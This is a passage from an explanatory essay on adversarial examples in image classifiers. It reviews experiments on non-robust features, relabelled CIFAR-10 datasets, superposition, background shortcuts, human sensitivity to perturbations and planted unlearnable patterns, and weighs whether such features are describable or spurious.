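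Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing the brightness feature in equal parts with a fine pattern that has no usefulness produces a feature with usefulness of about 0.21 and a penalty of about 0.71. This mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all its usefulness comes from brightness. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because it implies that every collection of images has non-robust features. The case that non-robust features are a real property of image data therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

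### Rebuilding a dataset from a robust network

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They trained a robust ResNet-50. For each training picture, say of a ship, they picked another at random, say of a frog. They changed the frog picture's pixels in 1,000 small steps to bring the response of the robust network's last internal layer as close as possible to its response to the ship picture. They then labelled the result "ship".

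This should transfer the features that the robust network uses. The other features should stay as they were in the frog picture, which the researchers chose at random, so those features shouldn't predict the label. The method assumes that changing one set of features leaves the others unchanged, which nobody can guarantee.

They trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test pictures. They also repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The perturbation sizes in the table are the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so a perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2 of the 255 steps between black and white.

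| Training pictures and method | Accuracy, unmodified pictures | Accuracy, perturbation of 0.25 | Accuracy, perturbation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

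The network in the third row withstands about half of the smaller attacks without being trained to resist any. Its training method was the same as in the first row, so its vulnerability must depend partly on the data.

Later tests suggest that the rebuilding removes non-robust features only partly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on rebuilt pictures with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. At size 0.5, accuracy ranged from 8.24 to 20.76%, depending on how the researchers flipped, cropped and recoloured the training pictures. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker to change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Accuracy was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network and 2.0% for one trained on rebuilt pictures.

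Crawford and colleagues then used the second of these networks to rebuild the dataset again. The new pictures looked much more like those rebuilt from an ordinary network than like those from a robust one. Ordinary training had apparently found non-robust features in the supposedly robust pictures. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset doesn't fully determine which features a network learns from it, because robust features can contain non-robust ones.

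The rebuilt pictures in the fourth row of the table tend to resemble the random starting picture, so most of their labels look wrong. The network trained on them still correctly classified 87.68% of the original test pictures. But an ordinary network also uses robust features, and the rebuilding may copy some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues needed a different construction to test non-robust features alone.

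### Training on labels that look wrong

The researchers started with an ordinary classifier and chose a target class for each training picture. They altered each picture until the classifier assigned it to the target class, using *projected gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 steps and a limit of 0.5. They labeled each altered picture with its target class, trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, and tested it on unmodified pictures with their true labels.

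Ilyas and colleagues made two such datasets. In the random-target set, each picture's target is a class drawn at random. In the fixed-target set, the target is always the class after the picture's original one in the list, so to a person every bird appears to be mislabelled "cat" and every deer "dog". Restricted ImageNet, in the table, contains ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

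| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Chance is harder to define for Restricted ImageNet, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are breeds of dog. If the test pictures are spread evenly over all 203 classes, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled set favours that answer, since the random targets are evenly distributed and the fixed targets give every dog another label. Even so, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

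The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check for overfitting to the original. They scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed targets. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets, close to the original CIFAR-10 result, and 33.4% with fixed targets, about 10 points below the original.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target method to five collections of small medical images. The researchers trained their networks from scratch because pretrained weights could have supplied additional features. They found that useful non-robust features were common, though they did not use the more demanding fixed targets.

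Nakkiran points out that someone could use the same effect to sabotage a dataset. An attacker could perturb every CIFAR-10 training picture towards the next class in the list but keep the correct labels. A network trained on these pictures would learn, for example, to associate the non-robust features of dogs with the label "deer". By the symmetry of the labels, it should assign ordinary test pictures to the previous class 43.7% of the time. Inspecting the training data, or describing it with a captioning model, would probably reveal nothing wrong with the pictures or labels.

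### Why fixed targets give stronger evidence

With random targets, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the new label, but the perturbation can create a weak relation. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker can change it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. Half of the cats and half of the dogs get the label "cat", and the perturbation raises their feature values to 1.1 and −0.9, which average 0.1. The perturbation lowers the values of the pictures labelled "dog" to 0.9 and −1.1, which average −0.1. A network can learn from this small difference that higher values mean "cat", which is correct on ordinary pictures.

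With fixed targets, every dog is labeled "cat" and has a robust feature value of −0.9, and every cat is labeled "dog" and has a value of 0.9. A network that learned this feature would be wrong on ordinary pictures. Robust features therefore lower the fixed-target score, so they can't explain the 43.7%.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much robust features contribute. Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, proved that small perturbations could not destroy them, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when trained on the random-target set and 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-target set.

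Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the current version of the original paper gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. The 88% may come from the wrong column or from a different version. With 63.3% as the total, the leak accounts for about a quarter of the accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing (13.5 of 53.3 points), a larger share than in Goh's comparison. The share could be larger still, because Goh tested only linear features and calls the figure a weak lower bound.

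In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from a robust network, which should leave few non-robust features to exploit. New networks trained on the perturbed data scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed targets.

The fixed targets also rule out the mixed features that Goh constructed from a useful robust part and a useless fragile part. As Engstrom and colleagues explain, a small perturbation could reverse only the fragile part. The useful part would still correlate with the original class, so the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label.

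In another of the *Distill* comments, Eric Wallace suggests that the new network might just be copying the old one, which researchers call distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own claim, because a network that copied features that fail on ordinary pictures would also fail on those pictures. Their reply seems right. The information about the labels comes from the old network, but the final test uses unaltered pictures, so those pictures must contain features that the new network has learned to use.

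Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on the fixed-target set. The architectures that classified ordinary images more accurately were also easier to fool with perturbations computed for the original ResNet-50. This is expected if different networks learn some of the same non-robust features.

### Perturbations that carry nothing to learn

Nakkiran accepts that standard attacks exploit features but argues that other attacks exploit defects, or "bugs", in a particular network. To find such attacks, Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. Each step of the attack changed the picture to push the target network towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the right one.

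With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%). But it caused the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

Nakkiran then made fixed-target sets with both attacks. In the table, "true label" is accuracy on ordinary test pictures. "Shifted label" is how often the network instead gave the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of the training pictures. "Overall size" is the square-root measure used above. The table also includes the earlier results.

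| Source | Perturbation | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Standard, overall size 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | From a robust network, overall size 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran | Standard, overall size 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | Standard, up to 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring, overall size 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
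| Nakkiran | Non-transferring, up to 8/255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned almost entirely from the visible content. Those perturbations fooled one network but contained nothing that another network could use on ordinary pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues cite the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. In Nakkiran's experiments with two standard attacks, this preference was reversed under the attack that limits each pixel value to a change of 8/255. The networks and training settings also differed, so the attack may not be the only reason for the reversal, but the 43.7% isn't a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

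Nakkiran also built a classification task in which overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable. The images are nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the classes even if an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. It then failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

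Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. In their view, some come from useful non-robust features and others from defects, and repairing the defects would leave the non-robust features in place. The two sides agree on this, but how common each kind is remains an open question.

### How many attacks use features

Crawford and colleagues addressed that question by checking whether other networks respond to a perturbation. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same settings but different random starting weights, and averaged the four outputs. Their score for a perturbed picture is

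JS(average output for original, average output for perturbed) / typical JS between the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between ordinary pictures from the original class and those from the target class. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing a cat with a dog would. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change, so the attack has probably found a bug in one network.

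The table gives their results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column counts successful attacks only.

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful attacks were bug-like when only the smallest changes were allowed, and almost none were at 8/255. Bugs apparently often need a smaller change than features do, but standard attacks exploit features instead once the limit allows it. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, showed a similar pattern, with the bug-like share falling from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

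Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, so the percentages depend on the chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the share at 1/255 is only 23.1%.

Their other tests support the distinction. They perturbed pictures with a standard attack and with Nakkiran's, then slightly cropped, rotated, flipped and recoloured them at random, as they had in training. With the standard attack, the network still gave the wrong target label to 95.1% of the pictures. With Nakkiran's, it did so for only 3.9% and went back to the right label for 85.7%. New networks trained on Nakkiran-style perturbations also learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures, scoring 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones.

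Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours networks whose errors don't increase much when their weights change slightly. It reduced the bug-like share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per pixel value needed to alter the features shared by the networks stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. So an engineer could remove many of the bugs from a classifier without making its features more robust.

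### Features that other training methods ignore

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should be called useful. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, as edges and colours do. They built two versions of CIFAR-10, one from a robust network and one from an ordinary network, and tried four training methods on them: ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning, masked-image modelling (in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture) and diffusion modelling (in which it removes added noise).

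The last three methods don't use labels, so Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network afterwards. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original pictures. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Supervised learning from the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet reached 0.645, so the failure was specific to the other methods.

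Li and colleagues found that non-robust features computed with one training method were less useful to networks trained with another. When they used a contrastive network to compute the features, a new contrastive network scored 60.02% with them on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network scored only 18.71%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs of supervised network but poorly between training methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular kind of training.

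The experiment may be somewhat biased against non-robust features. Pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network look mostly like the random starting picture. Training without labels strongly favors learning that visible content, which is unrelated to the label, over retaining a faint pattern. Contrastive learning also alters its training pictures heavily, which probably makes faint patterns even harder to learn.

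The results count against the idea that every capable vision system must discover the same non-robust features. They don't contradict the fixed-target experiment, because that experiment concerns supervised networks. Someone auditing a supervised classifier still needs to know which features it uses, even if a diffusion model would ignore them.

### Features that share directions inside a network

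A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's numbers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of only 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles. *Superposition* is the name for storing more features than there are dimensions, which makes some of the directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a network reads for feature *j* as

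*a*_j + Σ *a*_i (*v*_i · *v*_j), summed over the other features *i*

Here *a*_i is how active feature *i* is, and *v*_i is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. It normally stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each by 0.1, they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target.

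Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each part of the input gives evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore compute the right answer after any perturbation. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the directions the theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

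Attacks also transferred between networks that had arranged their features similarly. When correlations in the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network learned its own arrangement.

This result is a problem for the score that Crawford and colleagues use, because they treat a response from other networks as a sign that a perturbation has changed features of the data. In the artificial task, a perturbation can transfer because the networks have the same overlaps, even though it leaves the right answer unchanged and would not fool a network with enough dimensions. Their score would probably count such a perturbation as feature-based, so the shares of feature-based attacks on photographs could be too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

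The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a layer of two numbers but only 0.16 with a layer of ten. The two-number network also classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so overlap could matter in them too. They claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

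Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were better for robust networks, which suggests less superposition but could have another cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls the evidence from deep networks indirect and notes that the formula for the best attack doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

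Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelled datasets. In their account, a perturbation activates a mixture of many features, each useful for ordinary classification, so a new network can learn something real from it. The perturbation would then look like noise because so many unrelated features contribute to it, rather than because the data contain a single noise-like cue for dogs. Gorton and Lewis didn't test this explanation, as their experiments were about the link between superposition and robustness.

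### What the accuracy figures bound

The 43.7% accuracy for fixed targets is a lower bound on how well non-robust features can predict CIFAR-10 labels, because the visible content pulled the network towards wrong answers and the attack may not have inserted every useful non-robust feature. It is evidence that a network can learn these features, and the new network had no other features that could help it.

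The robust network in the original paper scored 90.83% on unmodified pictures, presumably with little help from non-robust features. That score and the other network's 43.7% add up to 134.5%, so both networks must have been right on at least 34.5% of the test pictures. Either kind of feature was enough for those pictures, and an ordinary network might use one, the other or both. Dividing 43.7 by 95.3 therefore doesn't show that an ordinary network bases 46% of its correct answers on non-robust features.

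Attacks give more direct evidence that a network relies on non-robust features. A perturbation of size 0.25 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 4.49%, so its predictions depend on something that such a small change can alter. But some of those errors may come from bugs. An attack can also push hundreds of faint features toward the wrong class at once, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs, so a feature that helps reverse a prediction under attack may have contributed only slightly to the original one.

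On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives 95.25% accuracy and adversarial training gives 90.83%. This gap of about 4 points is a rough estimate of how much accuracy a network loses when it has to give up most of its non-robust features, though some of the gap may be due to other side effects of adversarial training. An ordinary network could still use non-robust features on nearly every picture, including the many it could have classified without them.

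## Why non-robust, indescribable and spurious are three different properties

If an ordinary network uses non-robust features on most photographs, concluding that it relies mostly on spurious features that nobody can name requires two further premises: that people cannot describe non-robust features, and that such features are spurious. Both appear in the literature. Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean "incomprehensible to humans". *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes as prevailing the argument that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious correlations that an attacker can manipulate.

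Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one that predicts the label on ordinary images but stops doing so under a small perturbation. Neither premise follows from this definition. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on how large a change the attacker may make. Whether it is describable depends on the reader, and whether it is spurious depends on the task and on where people will use the model. The table gives real examples.

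| Feature | Survives small perturbations? | Describable? | Spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land behind a bird | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| The exact mesh of a window screen | Probably | Only in part | For some uses |
| Small patterns within a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers | No | Indirectly | No |
| Faint patterns that predict CIFAR-10 labels | No | Not so far | Unclear |
| JPEG compression, in a detector of generated images | No | To specialists | Yes |
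| Invisible patterns planted in a training set | No | No | Yes |

Only the planted patterns clearly have all three of the properties that the inference runs together.

### Shortcuts that adversarial training leaves in place

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often makes a network rely more on backgrounds. If non-robust features were the spurious ones, it should make the network rely on them less.

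They began with a linear model that predicts a number from several features. Only the core features determine the number, but some spurious features are correlated with them. Under the worst perturbation of size ε, the model's expected squared error is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

Here σ is the typical error without an attack, θ is the list of the model's weights, ‖θ‖ is their overall size, and c₁ ≈ 0.80 and c₂ ≈ 0.36 are constants. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights, even if they make the model slightly less accurate on ordinary data.

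Suppose a model puts a weight of 1 on one core feature, and three spurious features nearly duplicate it. The model could instead put a weight of ¼ on each of the four. If the attack is limited in Euclidean norm, as in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Spreading the weight reduces ‖θ‖ from 1 to √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5. The attack then shifts the prediction only half as far, because the attacker has to spread the same perturbation budget over more features.

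If the limit applies to each input value separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is 1 in both cases, so using the spurious features brings no benefit. Using them can still help if they vary more than the core feature, because a feature that varies three times as much needs only a third of the weight.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against attacks limited in overall size and ten against attacks limited in how much they change each pixel value. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class or from random pictures. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more, and the difference measures how much a network relies on the background. This difference was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the first ten networks and five of the second ten. In relative terms, one adversarially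 trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

The results were similar on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its usual background. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. All ten networks in the first group had a larger gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than an ordinary network of the same design, as did six of the ten in the second. The theory is one possible explanation, and another is that adversarial training removes some of the fine detail that distinguishes one bird from another, so the last layer has little besides the background to use.

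Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, so they might do worse on any unusual picture. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on unusual pictures by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio stayed about the same for the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, which keep their backgrounds. It fell for ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took of household objects at home. ObjectNet also has unusual viewpoints and rotations, so backgrounds may not explain the whole drop.

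A planted shortcut can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most pictures from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same link. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large as the gain on unperturbed pictures. The setting is artificial, but the result shows that removing spurious features can make a classifier less robust to attack.

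An adversarially trained classifier therefore still needs an audit for ordinary shortcuts, such as backgrounds and tints. Because these are easy to name, a word-based tool may suit such a classifier better than an ordinary network.

### Robust patterns that are hard to describe

Frequency shortcuts also seem to resist attack fairly well. Wang and colleagues tested their four ImageNet models with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel value in a single step in the direction that increases the model's error. They allowed changes of up to 4/255. In every model, classes with frequency shortcuts kept a higher average accuracy than the rest, and the difference was especially clear for strong shortcuts. CCT, the model with the most shortcut classes, was also the most accurate under attack. Their explanation is that adversarial noise hardly changes an image's texture, and most of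 these shortcuts correspond to textures. In one photograph, such a shortcut helped a model recognise a dugong, a sea mammal, after an attack.

This evidence is indirect. The shortcut classes were also easier to recognise without an attack, and a single-step attack is weak. CCT differs from the other models in design and training as well as in its number of shortcuts. Still, one would expect the opposite result if frequency shortcuts were generally fragile.

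Some of these shortcuts, such as the mesh of a window screen, can be only partly described. A feature can also be hard to describe without being spurious. Levinson and Majid give the example of the proportions of your grandmother's face, which a face-recognition system should use.

### Fragile patterns that belong to the object

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, rather than statistical artefacts unrelated to the visible object. For example, a network might respond to a tiny pattern in the texture of a dog's nose. An attacker could alter that texture slightly without changing what a person sees. The paper calls such features "entangled" with robust ones.

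To look for entangled features, they trained networks on relabelled pictures like those Ilyas and colleagues made, so that the networks learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt from a robust network. Only robust features should predict the label in these pictures, so a network that had learned only unrelated artefacts should do no better than chance. The ranges in the table cover pictures rebuilt from robust networks of four strengths.

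| Dataset and relabelling | Ordinary test pictures | Rebuilt test pictures | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The fixed-target rows are the better evidence because robust features can only lower their scores. Those scores are close to chance on CIFAR-10 but about twice chance on ImageNet-9, a set of small ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes.

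The experiment depends on the rebuilt pictures containing no unrelated artefacts, and later results from Crawford and colleagues make this doubtful. But they explain those results by saying that robust features can contain non-robust ones, which is close to entanglement. Springer and colleagues claim only that at least some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones.

Springer and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on pictures rebuilt from other networks. It correctly classified 79.9% of those from a slightly robust network but only 58.3% of those from another ordinary one. They suggest that a dog's nose contains many small patterns that predict "dog" equally well, and that different networks learn different ones. If so, we might learn little about one network from an exact description of the pattern another uses.

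Entanglement would make some non-robust features indirectly describable. An auditor might be unable to describe the tiny pattern that a network uses, but could report that the network depends on the dog's nose. Sorting ordinary photographs by whether a nose is visible would pick out many of the same pictures as sorting them by the pattern. The description would fail on an attacked picture, where the nose is still visible but the pattern has changed, but it might be good enough for auditing a classifier that handles ordinary photographs.

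### Human sensitivity to perturbations

People are also slightly sensitive to some of the perturbations that fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the eye, and allowed changes of up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People can see changes of that size, but the changes don't alter what they take the object to be when they have time to look.

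Perturbations might lower accuracy just by making a picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbations upside down. The flipped versions hardly affected two networks held back for testing, changing fewer than 1.5% of their predictions. Most participants were less accurate with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. In another test, neither option was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance would predict.

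*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. A separate group with unlimited time still made more errors on the upright versions, 13.5% against 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect may come from perturbations covering important parts of the picture.

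They therefore ran further experiments with changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps and no time limit. In one of these, 389 participants saw two versions of a photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Both questions used the same pairs of pictures, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain choices that matched the alteration on both questions.

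On average, people's choices matched the perturbation about 55 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a change of only two steps, the figure was 52%. For a network that was not used to compute the perturbations, it was 85.3%. The human effect is reliable because so many people took part, but it is tiny in any single judgement.

Researchers disagree about how far human and machine labels match for other kinds of adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could predict the labels machines would give to images such as television static and collages. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that this agreement was weak, depended on the choice of images and answer options, and fell to near chance when they controlled for such details. Some participants had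 apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, which used faint changes to natural photographs and pairs of nearly identical pictures.

Even the better evidence doesn't show that people can describe these features, because participants judged which picture looked more like a cat without saying what made it look that way. A reader who sorted pictures with 52% accuracy would be of no use to an auditor. Two findings suggest what a description might contain. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations broke up or strengthened edges and altered textures. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to choose perturbations with stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. But a description such as "slightly altered edges" does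 not distinguish a change towards "cat" from one towards "truck".

### Real patterns or artefacts?

The relabelled-dataset experiments showed that non-robust features help networks classify new test pictures, so the features are not just random noise in the training data. Buckner warns that they could still be *artefacts* rather than real properties of the objects. Artefacts carry useful information but come partly from the process that produces or analyses the data.

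A lens flare is an artefact of this kind. It shows fairly well where the lamp is, but its appearance depends on the lens. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly on sunny days, but it was not a property of the forest. A network's non-robust features might likewise arise from how it processes certain pictures.

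A feature that people don't notice isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Those contrasts are real and may matter for mating. A network might detect an equally real feature in photographs of cats.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell the difference. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which features, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators produce. They could try many methods on the same data and put more trust in features that keep appearing. They could also check whether the feature helps them control the thing itself. For example, treating the migraine aura does not change the forest.

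Existing experiments are a partial version of the second test, and their results are mixed. Supervised networks with different designs share some non-robust features, but the networks that Li and colleagues trained without labels used them much less.

An auditor can reasonably care less about whether a feature is real than about whether it keeps predicting the label when the data change. The grass under a cow is real, but it is a shortcut, and a classifier that relies on it will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A program that locates lamps by their lens flares relies on an artefact, but it might work well for years if every picture comes from the same camera.

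By this standard, success on an ordinary test set is weak evidence about whether a feature is spurious. The networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 also did well on a second test set, but its collectors had tried to reproduce the original collection process, so it may contain many of the same camera and processing traces. A better test would use photographs of the same kinds of object taken with different cameras and processed with different software. A non-robust feature that came from fur should lose less of its predictive power on these photographs than one that came from compression.

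A feature can keep predicting the label under one change in the data and fail under another, as the frequency shortcuts on ImageNet did. Calling a feature spurious therefore means little without specifying which changes the classifier has to handle. Researchers don't yet know enough about most non-robust features to say whether they are spurious under any of the changes that matter.

### Fragile shortcuts, natural and planted

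Some non-robust features are also spurious, such as the JPEG cue in the generated-image detectors that Grommelt and colleagues tested. Compression too mild for most people to see was often enough to reverse a detector's answer. But this cue can be described in words, as JPEG compression.

Planted patterns can be much harder to describe. In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Hanxun Huang and colleagues created some to protect people's photographs from being used as training data without permission. They added a faint pattern to each training picture, computed to make the picture's correct label very easy for a network to predict. The labels stayed correct and the objects looked the same. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures classified about 95% of clean test pictures correctly, but one trained on the altered pictures classified only about 20% correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

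The objects were as visible in the altered pictures as in the originals, so the network could have learned to recognise them. Instead, it mostly learned the planted patterns, which the clean test pictures did not contain. This is strong evidence that a network can rely more on a cue that people cannot see than on one they can.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Da Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple reason. The patterns that several such methods produce are almost linearly separable, which means that a classifier that only computes weighted sums can sort them by class almost perfectly from the patterns alone, without the photographs. Yu and colleagues then generated artificial patterns with this property, and these damaged training about as much as the carefully computed ones. Networks apparently rely on the patterns because they are so easy to learn, which fits Hermann and colleagues'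 findings.

A word-based audit would probably miss the planted patterns. If the validation pictures contained the same patterns, the classifier would make few errors to examine. If they lacked the patterns, it would fail on cats of every kind, and the captions would not help explain the errors. But natural shortcuts are unlikely to be this extreme, since nobody designed them to be both easy to learn and almost perfectly predictive.

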